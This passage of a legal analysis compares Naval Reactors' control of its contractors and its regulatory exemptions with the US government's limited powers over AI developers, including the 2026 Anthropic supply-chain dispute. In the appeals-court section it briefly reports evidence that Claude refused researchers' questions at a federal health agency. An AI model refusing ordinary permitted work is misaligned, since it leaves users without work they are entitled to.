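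The main weakness in Naval Reactors' control over the shipyards is the way their contracts are priced. The Navy usually buys submarines and carriers on fixed-price incentive contracts, under which the builder shares any overrun. A stricter instruction can therefore cost the yard money, which gives it a reason to argue. Much of Rickover's quarrel with the shipbuilders was about who should pay for changes. In the 1978 settlement of Electric Boat's claims, its owner, General Dynamics, accepted a loss of $359 million.

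The Navy also has little choice of shipbuilder, because only two yards in the country build nuclear ships. In 1975 Newport News stopped work on the nuclear cruiser *Arkansas* in a contract dispute, and the government had to go to federal court to get construction restarted. The government would soon replace a laboratory operator that did this, but it cannot bring in a new operator at a yard it does not own.

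Inspectors cannot watch every weld, so the Navy depends heavily on shipyards to enforce their own procedures. In September 2024 Huntington Ingalls, which owns the Newport News shipyard, reported to the Justice Department that some welders there had knowingly violated procedures on submarines and carriers. Public accounts did not indicate that reactor plants were affected.

The director has much more power over a shipyard at the end of construction. The Navy supplies the reactor's main components and its fuel, which the yard does not own. The reactor cannot start until Naval Reactors agrees, so the yard has to satisfy the director before it can deliver the ship and collect its final payments.

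The Navy's own yards need no such contracts, because their workers are government employees.

#### Component makers

The government's contractual ties to component makers are less direct. The Navy often buys through a purchasing company, Bechtel Plant Machinery, or the laboratories place the orders. For fiscal year 2020, Fluor planned to commit $283 million to five "major program suppliers", according to the U.S. Department of Energy. These included Electric Boat, Huntington Ingalls, and two makers of reactor parts and fuel, BWX Technologies and Nuclear Fuel Services.

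The government generally has no contract with a subcontractor and cannot sue it for breach. The buyer that placed the order has to write the specifications and inspection rights into the subcontract and enforce them. If a forging fails a test, Naval Reactors tells the buyer to reject it, and the buyer tells the supplier.

A priority rating strengthens the government's position with these firms. The Fluor contract is rated DX, the higher of two grades in a federal system that puts defense orders ahead of a supplier's other work. Bechtel's was rated DO, the lower grade. A company that makes large valves for commercial customers as well can therefore be legally required to put the laboratory's order first, even if another customer would pay more.

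| | Laboratories | Private shipyards | Component makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | Government | Company | Company |
| Contract with the government | Yes | Yes | Often only through a buyer |
| What the company has promised | To follow instructions | To build a ship to specifications | To make a part to specifications |
| Effect of a costly instruction on the company | Almost none | It may bear part of the cost | Depends on the price terms |
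| Say over senior staff | Approval of key appointments | Qualification rules for nuclear work | Qualification rules, through the buyer |
| Replacing the company | About three months | No practical way | Possible if another maker exists |

### Who answers for the contractor's acts

Naval Reactors' close control over its contractors raises the question of whether their acts are legally the government's. Two federal appeals courts faced this question within about a year of each other.

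#### The collapsed deck in Idaho

Leonard Chapman, a Navy enlisted man, was injured when a deck collapsed under him while he was on duty at the government's reactor site in Idaho. Westinghouse operated the site and had designed and made the deck, so Chapman sued the company under Idaho law. A serviceman cannot sue the government for an injury that arises from his service. Westinghouse argued that Chapman was in effect suing the government, because its contract obliged the Energy Department to repay any judgment against it. The district court agreed and ended the case.

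The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Chapman v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1990). The court reasoned that the government's promise to repay Westinghouse was a private bargain, not a federal policy. The law on veterans' benefits would not block Chapman's claim, but the court left open whether it might block the government from repaying Westinghouse if Westinghouse lost.

Westinghouse also claimed the protection that government employees have. In rejecting this claim, the court relied on *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), in which the Supreme Court had refused to treat companies running government nuclear laboratories as part of the government for tax purposes. Westinghouse worked for profit, and its contract called it "the Contractor" and stated that its staff were not government employees. The 2008 Bechtel contract contains nearly the same sentence.

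Westinghouse's last argument was the military contractor defense, which protects a supplier from claims over defective design. The supplier must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment matched them, and that it warned the government of any dangers known only to the supplier. Westinghouse did not meet the first requirement, because nothing showed that the government had approved a precise design for the deck.

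Chapman could sue Westinghouse because nobody in Washington had paid attention to the deck, but the same test could come out differently for a reactor valve. Naval Reactors approves valve designs in detail, so a company that followed them would have a much better defense. A company may be less liable for work that the director controls more closely.

(The opinion also traces the department's rules on reimbursing contractors to the 1982 order. That is doubtful, since the order contains nothing about paying contractors.)

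#### The security notice at Knolls

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, decided *Bordell v. General Electric* in 1991. General Electric, which then ran Knolls, had sent its staff a security notice about the penalties for disclosing information. Frank Bordell, a Knolls employee, argued that the notice violated the First Amendment by discouraging employees from speaking publicly. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so he would have had to show that General Electric was acting for the government when it issued the notice.

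The court did not decide whether the company had acted for the government. It ruled that Bordell had no standing to sue because he had no objective evidence that the notice had stopped him from saying anything. A company that enforces the Energy Department's secrecy rules on the department's instructions arguably acts for the government in a way that a company building a deck does not.

Employees at these sites also have less whistleblower protection than others in the nuclear industry. In 1992 Congress extended the main nuclear whistleblower law to the Energy Department's contractors, except those covered by the 1982 order. More general laws on contractors' employees may still protect them.

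### A manager who refuses

Suppose the engineers at Bettis have redesigned the leaking submarine valve. The director wants them to repeat the pressure test at a higher temperature. The manager in charge refuses because the first results were good and another test would take four months. The director could take these steps, roughly in order of severity:

| Step | Legal source | Limit |
|---|---|---|
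| Question the manager and the engineers who ran the test | Section 6 of the order; the contract's clause on access to personnel | Provides information only |
| Send the company a written instruction | The contract's statement of work and its clause on direction and control | Must be consistent with the contract |
| Order the test as a change to the contract | The changes clause | Needs a contracting officer; the company can ask for more money |
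| Stop funding other work on the valve, or reject the cost of work that ignored the instruction | Financial plans and the cost clauses | The company can dispute a rejected cost |
| Call the parent company | The clause naming a responsible corporate official, and the parent's guarantee | The parent decides what to do about the manager |
| Hold back future work | Performance assessments, which affect later budgets | Slow |
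| Give the test to another contractor | Government ownership of the valve, the data and the test equipment | Another firm must have the skill |
| End the contract | The termination clause | The government still owes the company its allowable costs, and must find a successor |

Most refusals would end once the manager received the written instruction. He can object that the test is unnecessary, but the contract lets the government decide that. He has a stronger case if he thinks the test would be unsafe or illegal, since no contract can require a company to break the law.

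The company can formally dispute the instruction and appeal the contracting officer's decision, but the standard disputes clause requires it to keep working and to comply with the decision while it waits for the result. It would therefore have to run the test before the dispute was resolved. Since the government pays for the test, very little money would be in dispute.

The director cannot dismiss the manager, who works for Fluor. He can tell the company that it has lost his confidence, and he has a say in choosing the successor if the post is on the key list. Refusing a technical instruction could not be prosecuted, because it breaches the contract but does not violate the Atomic Energy Act. Terminating Fluor's contract over one test would make little sense, because the next operator would probably hire the same engineers and perhaps the same manager.

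## Setting its own safety standards, and exemption from outside regulators

Naval Reactors writes and enforces the safety rules for the tests it orders at the Bettis laboratory, so a manager there who thought a test was dangerous would have few outsiders to complain to. A manager at a commercial power station could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant but did not design or order it.

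### The power to write and enforce standards

Sections 5(c) and 8(a) of the 1982 order, which each cover one department, put the director in charge of "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" on reactor safety and radiation as they affect the environment, workers, operators and the public.

Both sections cover reactors and radiation but not ordinary industrial hazards such as asbestos or falls from ladders. The director also controls these hazards at the laboratories, because the Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy Department authority over its contractors' health and safety. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) describes the program as "solely responsible" for workers' safety there. Other Navy offices handle non-radiological hazards in the Navy's own yards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA),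 the general workplace regulator, handles them in the private yards.

The director's radiation standards are often stricter than the general ones. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the program keeps workers' exposure to airborne radioactivity below a tenth of the usual limit. Since 1971, its ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot.

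The director can also change these standards more easily than a civilian regulator could. Federal agencies must normally publish a draft regulation and invite comments, but the law exempts military functions and matters relating to contracts. The director can therefore tighten or loosen most of these standards without telling the public.

Neither section of the order stops another agency from regulating the same reactor. The program's exemptions come from other texts, some older than the order.

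### Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Atomic Energy Act requires a license to build or run a reactor, but section 110, printed in the U.S. Code as *Exclusions from license requirement*, makes two exceptions that apply to naval reactors. The first is for facilities built or run "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The Energy Department inherited this exception from the Atomic Energy Commission, and it covers the land-based prototypes. The second, which covers the ships, is for reactors that the President has authorized the Defense Department to make or acquire, and for their use by that department or its contractors.

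In 1980, Congress added a second barrier to NRC licensing on the Energy side. *Restriction on Licensing Requirement for Certain Defense Activities and Facilities*, now section 6106 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars spending appropriated money for "any purpose related to licensing" of the department's defense facilities by the NRC. The Secretary of Energy therefore could not use appropriated money to prepare a license application for a prototype reactor.

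Both provisions are statutes that predate the 1982 order, so they would survive its repeal, and only Congress can withdraw them. The President has some control over the ships' exemption because it depends on his authorization, which he could in principle withhold from a future reactor.

Naval Reactors has nevertheless had the NRC and its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, review its ship reactor designs. The director can reject their advice.

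The NRC may soon give more weight to other agencies' approvals. Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an April 2026 proposal that would let a company cite an earlier Energy or Defense Department authorization as evidence that a commercial design is safe. The reactor must have been tested, and the company must explain any changes. The proposal is aimed at new commercial designs, not submarine plants, whose details are secret.

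### Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988, after safety problems at the nuclear weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review the Energy Department's defense sites. The board makes public recommendations, which the Secretary must answer but can refuse. The U.S. Code's definition of the facilities the board oversees excludes "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344".

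This exemption is also statutory, but it uses the order to define its scope. The statute's definition of the facilities the board oversees has two paragraphs, one for reactors and production plants and one for nuclear waste storage, and the exclusion appears only in the first. The board could argue that spent fuel stored at the program's Idaho site falls under the second. The better reading is that Congress meant to exclude the whole program, since the exclusion covers any "activity" under the order. Spent fuel awaiting examination is also not clearly waste.

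### The Energy Department's own rules

The Energy Department has four sets of safety rules for its contractors, in parts 820, 830, 835 and 851 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The program's position differs under each.

Part 820, on enforcement, applies to the program but puts the director in charge. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes naval work only from the subparts on interpreting the rules and granting exemptions, and makes the director responsible for both. The director also investigates violations and issues notices of them, which can include a fine.

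Contested fines, however, are the one matter in the Energy Department's rules on which the director can police a contractor but not judge it. A company that contests a fine can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and nobody who investigated the case, or who works for the investigator, may help decide it. The Secretary issues the final order.

Parts 830 and 835 do not apply to naval work, which limits what the director can enforce. The remaining requirements include compliance orders from the Secretary and a rule that contractors' nuclear safety information must be complete and accurate, so a falsified test record at Bettis could lead to a fine. A breach of one of the director's unpublished technical standards would normally be handled under the contract.

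Part 830 requires contractors to have quality assurance programs and documented safety analyses. *Exclusions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts activities under the director's authority from these requirements. Part 835 sets radiation limits for workers and, as FindLaw prints it, excludes the same activities. Radiation doses from those activities still count, as far as practicable, toward a worker's limit under the department's rules. For example, if a technician moves from Knolls to a weapons laboratory in the middle of a year, the dose received at Knolls that year counts toward the limit at the laboratory.

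Part 851 covers ordinary workplace safety. It does not apply to sites run under the director's authority, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusions*, and a statute requires this exemption. In December 2002, Congress ordered the department to write the rules and provided that they "shall not apply" to any facility or activity of the program, according to the U.S. Code's *Worker health and safety rules for Department of Energy nuclear facilities*.

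| Regulator or rule | Exemption | Basis | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing of prototypes | Complete | Two statutes | Congress |
| NRC licensing of ships' reactors | Complete | Statute, plus the President's authorization | Congress; the President for future reactors |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Complete, on the better reading | Statute that refers to the order | Congress |
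| Part 820, enforcement | Partial; the director is the enforcer | Regulation | The Secretary, within the limits of Section 5(c) |
| Part 830, nuclear safety management | Complete | Regulation | The same |
| Part 835, radiation protection | Complete, but doses count | Regulation | The same |
| Part 851, workplace safety | Complete | Statute and regulation | Congress |

Section 5(c) limits how the Secretary of Energy can remove the exclusions from parts 830 and 835, although they look like the easiest to remove because he can amend a regulation by publishing a proposal and considering comments. If he applied part 835 to Bettis and gave its enforcement to his own safety office, he would take away work that Section 5(c), which Congress has kept in force, requires him to assign to the director. He could probably apply the department's limits as a minimum and leave the director to enforce them,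 but even that would be open to dispute, because the director would no longer be "prescribing" the standard.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) excluded parts 820, 830 and 835 from a plan to give regulations expiry dates, because they support the government's indemnity for nuclear contractors. In January the department proposed changes to part 851 to speed up the testing of new reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). Whatever changes the department adopts, the 2002 statute exempts Naval Reactors from part 851.

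A 2000 law compensates Energy Department contractors' employees who became ill from their work, but the U.S. Code's definition of the department's facilities under that law excludes buildings and operations covered by the 1982 order. As a result, a former Bettis technician with cancer generally has to rely on state workers' compensation.

### What still binds the program

#### Environmental law

The order does not exempt the program from environmental statutes. The Naval Sea Systems Command's page *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* states that the program must meet federal, state and local environmental laws. NEPA, a 1970 law, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them.

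The Clean Air Act also applies to radioactive emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the dose that a shipyard's airborne releases may give any member of the public to 10 millirem a year, of which no more than 3 may come from radioactive iodine. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender estimate the actual maximum dose at less than 1 millirem, using the EPA's required computer program. They also compare their results with NRC guidelines, which do not bind the shipyards.

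States have less power over radioactivity itself. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not cover radioactive materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act, so a state cannot use a water permit to limit a prototype's radioactive discharges, though it can regulate the chemicals discharged with them. The Navy buries old submarine reactor compartments at Hanford, in Washington State, and the state regulates them as dangerous waste because their shielding contains lead.

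Several environmental laws allow exemptions for national security, but they give that power to the President. The director would have to ask him.

#### The Idaho litigation

Idaho's dispute with the Energy Department shows how much a state could achieve with these laws. The Navy had sent its spent fuel to Idaho for examination since 1957, and much of it stayed there. In 1988 Governor Cecil Andrus began turning away shipments of nuclear waste from other states because the Energy Department had not kept its promise to remove the waste already in Idaho.

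The dispute went to federal court in 1991, over fuel from a commercial reactor in Colorado. In June 1993 Judge Harold Ryan ruled that the department had not properly studied the effects of bringing more spent fuel to Idaho. He ordered a full environmental impact statement and stopped all the shipments, including the Navy's, in the meantime. The Navy then had to negotiate with the governor for a few shipments it considered essential.

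The director's authority under the 1982 order was no defense, because the question before Ryan was whether the government had done the study that NEPA required, and it had not. He did not have to decide whether the director's standards were safe.

The department finished its study in April 1995 and decided to continue sending naval fuel to Idaho. Andrus's successor, Phil Batt, sued again, and the parties settled that October. The court made the settlement an enforceable order with these main terms:

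- The Navy could send no more than 575 shipments through 2035.
- The government must remove spent fuel from Idaho by January 1, 2035, or pay the state $60,000 a day.
- Idaho can ask the court to stop further shipments if the government breaks the agreement.

Idaho's voters rejected an attempt to cancel the deal in 1996. A 2008 amendment let the Navy continue sending fuel after 2035, as long as it keeps no more than 9 metric tons there at a time.

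The government made 929 container shipments of naval spent fuel from the start of the program to the end of 2025, according to Mueller and colleagues. The fuel must leave Idaho for a permanent repository or a storage site elsewhere, and neither exists yet. Idaho has no say over reactor design, but it can enforce a limit on what the Navy does with its spent fuel. If shipments stopped for long, fuel would accumulate at the shipyards and eventually delay refueling.

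#### Auditors, Congress and the courts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the program's laboratories and prototypes in *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991). It found adequate procedures for protecting workers and the environment. No one in the program had exceeded the federal radiation limit since 1967, or the program's own limit since 1984. GAO also found minor accidents, pollution from past work that needed continuous monitoring, and a few wrongly classified documents.

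GAO auditors noted that the program had previously been exempt from oversight, and that some federal and state environmental agencies had "recently been permitted access" to its sites. GAO cannot order the director to change anything, but Congress can act on GAO's findings by attaching conditions to the program's funding.

Secrecy limits what a court can review. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Navy should have published an environmental study of a weapons depot in Hawaii. It held that the Navy did not have to reveal whether it planned to store nuclear weapons there, and that courts therefore could not determine whether it had complied with NEPA. A lawsuit that depended on the details of a submarine reactor could fail for the same reason. Idaho's case succeeded partly because it concerned shipping containers and storage pools, which are much less secret.

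### One office in every role

Naval Reactors designs its reactors, buys them, approves them for operation, writes their safety rules and investigates breaches of those rules. An engineer who has spent years on a component may be the wrong person to judge whether it is safe, and anyone who might overrule him works for the same director. The director also has reason to keep projects on schedule, because he must explain delays to the Navy and Congress.

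Congress accepted this argument for civilian reactors. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. When Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, it separated the two jobs, but Naval Reactors kept both. Under the resulting system, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, the NRC licenses commercial reactors and the Energy and Defense Departments can authorize the government's own.

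Defenders reply that a separate regulator would make the program less safe. An engineer who knows that someone else will check a valve may take less care over it. In the laboratories, according to Mueller and colleagues, managers and workers have primary responsibility for safety, and safety specialists assist and oversee them. An outside regulator would also need hundreds of people with clearances and naval reactor experience, nearly all of whom already work for the program.

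The Navy has its own interest in avoiding accidents, because its sailors live beside the reactors and one serious accident could close foreign ports to its ships. Unlike a commercial operator, the director of Naval Reactors does not lose money when a reactor is shut down. He does face pressure over schedules, which his engineers' expertise and the Navy's interest in avoiding accidents do not remove.

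Other agencies have treated the program as a model. NASA compared its safety practices with the Navy's before and after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and a Naval Reactors official signed NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). The board that investigated the accident also held up Naval Reactors as an example.

#### The safety record

NNSA claimed in 2009 that the program had operated reactors for more than 5,900 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or a harmful release of radioactivity. In 2025 the Navy took about 1,300 sediment samples from eleven harbor areas and detected no cobalt-60, the main radioactive product of its reactors. Earlier surveys had found low levels near a few piers. The laboratories and prototype sites had 0.73 recordable injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, compared with 2.6 in general industry in 2024, and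 have had no work-related deaths in forty years.

Most of this evidence comes from the program itself, and the director approves the annual reports. The EPA has surveyed the harbors independently and agreed with the Navy, but the 2026 report describes those surveys as done "previously". The injury comparison favors the program, since many laboratory employees work at desks while general industry includes factories and building sites.

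A record of no accidents in 5,900 reactor-years is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has not happened in a given number of trials, its rate is below about three divided by that number, with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit for naval reactors is therefore about one accident in 2,000 reactor-years, which would mean one roughly every twenty years with the 99 reactors the program had in 2023. The NRC aims for less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. The naval record is too short to show that the program's reactors meet that goal, so the case for believing that they do rests on their engineering.

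#### Falsified steel and bad welds

The clearest supplier fraud involved steel castings that Electric Boat and Newport News used in submarine hulls. Bradken, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made the castings. From 1985 to 2017, Bradken's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness test results for at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The company paid $10.9 million in 2020, and a court sentenced Thomas to thirty months in prison in 2022.

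Hull steel was the responsibility of SUBSAFE, not the director. SUBSAFE is a Navy program that certifies submarines' ability to keep out the sea and to surface in an emergency. It deliberately gives separate lines of authority to the managers who build a submarine, the engineers who set its standards and the inspectors who check compliance. Critics want much the same separation for Naval Reactors, but SUBSAFE did not detect this fraud for 32 years.

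Employees at Huntington Ingalls similarly brought to light the welding problem that the company reported in 2024. The Navy first counted 26 ships with suspect welds. Three were already in service, including the submarine *Hyman G. Rickover*, and the Navy judged them safe to operate. Neither case is known to have involved a reactor plant, but both matter to Naval Reactors because it buys through the same builders and relies on similar test certificates.

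#### False logs and stolen answers

Two other cases fell within the program's own responsibility. In 2007 sailors on the submarine *Hampton* skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for more than a month and forged the records. Navy examiners discovered this only near the end of the ship's deployment, during one of the program's routine inspections, and the Navy relieved the captain.

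Self-regulation did not prevent cheating at the training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where the Navy uses moored submarines to teach reactor operators. Senior enlisted instructors there had been sharing answers to a written examination they needed to qualify as supervisors. In February 2014, a sailor who had been offered the answers reported the cheating. By August, investigators had concluded that it had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy removed at least 34 sailors, and ten more were under criminal investigation.

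The cheating at Charleston is strong evidence against the program's internal checks, because Naval Reactors set the standard, ran the site and inspected it. The Navy had also had a warning in December 2010, when it relieved the captain of the submarine *Memphis* after members of his crew cheated on training examinations. An outside regulator might not have done better, since it would have seen the same excellent test scores, but it would have had less reason to trust them.

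#### The loss of the *Thresher*

These cases all involve people who broke the rules, but the objection to self-regulation is stronger where the rules themselves are wrong. The loss of the submarine *Thresher* may be the most serious example. It sank off New England on April 10, 1963, in 8,500 feet of water, with 129 men on board. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the *Thresher* had too little power to drive itself to the surface and could not empty its ballast tanks fast enough to float up.

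Rickover was not responsible for the pipes and tanks, but he was responsible for the procedure for restarting the reactor. At the time, the procedure protected the plant by cutting off steam to the turbines after a shutdown, and restarting took several minutes. Naval Reactors later changed it so that crews could restore power sooner. Historians still disagree about what caused the sinking and whether a faster restart would have saved the ship.

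The program does not count the loss of the *Thresher* as a reactor accident, and the submarine's fuel has not caused significant contamination. But a reactor that shuts down safely can still leave a submarine without the power it needs to survive, and an office judged mainly on reactor safety may give that danger too little weight.

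## The legal powers the US government has over AI developers

No federal official has the kind of authority over an AI company that the director of Naval Reactors has over Bettis. Firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, choose their engineers and run their own tests. They do not need a federal license to train or release a model. Several federal departments have powers that affect these firms, but Congress created most of these powers for other purposes.

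| Power | What it can compel | Against whom | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts | Whatever the company agreed to supply | Companies that sign | Either side, under the contract's terms |
| Supply chain exclusion | Removal of a company's products from defense work | Suppliers and their customers among defense contractors | The Secretary of Defense, the courts or Congress |
| Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense | Priority for government orders; answers to government questions | Almost any company in the country | The President can stop using it; Congress can let it expire |
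| Emergency economic powers | A halt to dealings that involve a foreign interest | Anyone under US jurisdiction | The President or Congress, by ending the emergency |
| Export controls | A license before chips, software or know-how go to foreigners | Exporters and, for some work, any American | The Commerce Department or Congress |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Nothing | Companies that signed | Any company, by ignoring it |
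| State AI laws | Published safety plans and reports of incidents | The largest developers | The state, Congress or the courts |

### Defense contracts

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys AI much as it buys other software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the department's dealings with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

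The department could use Claude only under Anthropic's usage policy. The version for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model it had delivered.

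This is close to the reverse of the laboratory contracts, because it let the company restrict what the government did with the product.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

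Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

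Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. NNSA, the parent agency of the civilian half of Naval Reactors, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

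Neither post cited a statute. The formal decision came on March 3 and relied on two, which differ in one important respect:

- Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security computer systems if an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed it, Lawfare explains, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware onto the military's classified networks.
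- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid all business with Anthropic. As Just Security pointed out, it covers purchases of a small set of sensitive systems and is not a sanctions power.

#### Two courts, two results

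Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The California court blocked the government's actions within weeks, and on August 27 it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim because Anthropic had no access to delivered models. The day after the formal decision, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

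Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under FASCSA by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority distinguished Lin's ruling rather than rejecting it. The majority reasoned that the department did not have to show hostile intent because FASCSA refers to "any person". It also thought the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope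 Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The department feared that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. The California record makes this evidence look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to the operation. But the appeals court needed to find only that the Secretary's concern was reasonable, not that he was right.

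On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would succeed, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

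Both decisions stand for now. The government cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the FASCSA order remains in force. The department can therefore tell them to remove Claude from their work for it.

#### What exclusion can achieve

Exclusion can be expensive for a developer. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But exclusion cannot make a company change a model, repeat a test or admit an inspector, and it has little effect on a developer that does not sell to the government.

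The D.C. Circuit's reading also extends the power well beyond spies and saboteurs. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies would hesitate to add any safeguard the department might dislike, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. An AI oversight office would presumably want companies to add safeguards, but the government has so far used this power to punish a company for keeping two.

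### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is the most thorough legal survey of such powers. It concludes that current law does not give the government full authority to track and license AI hardware, the training of advanced models and their release, but it ranks the Defense Production Act first among the laws that could provide some of that authority.

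#### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the Defense Production Act authorizes priority ratings such as the DX rating on Fluor's laboratory contract. The government could use the same power in a crisis to claim cloud computing capacity, or chips that a manufacturer had promised to private buyers.

Title I also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense. In theory, he could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. That would amount to a partial licensing system without a new statute. The institute considers such use very unlikely. No President has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone from making something.

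The government could have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons were contract terms, so removing them would not necessarily have required a new model. But the act's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would have had a harder case if it had also wanted a model trained to refuse less, because that would have been a new product.

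#### Information and agreements

Section 705 of the act lets the President demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," and is the strongest existing basis for requiring developers to disclose what they are building. Section 708 allows companies to make voluntary agreements for the national defense with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The institute suggests that competing AI companies could use section 708 to share safety information or to agree on a pace for larger training runs.

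Congress has to renew the act every few years. It did so in 2019 for a term that ended in September 2025, and Hegseth still treated the act as available five months later. An oversight office that depended on the act would have to persuade Congress to renew its powers each time, whereas the 1982 order stays in force until Congress changes it.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

The federal government came closest to compulsory oversight of AI developers with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The reports had to cover the training and its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

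The order relied on the Defense Production Act, almost certainly section 705. Until then, the government had mostly used that section for one-time surveys of defense industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. By the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department was requiring reports, though it had not yet published any rule.

Opponents argued that the act concerned production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found those arguments weak but agreed that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that even surveys of this kind would "intrude inappropriately" on American business owners.

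Nobody tested the order in court. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Congress had never put it into a statute, so he could revoke it on his own.

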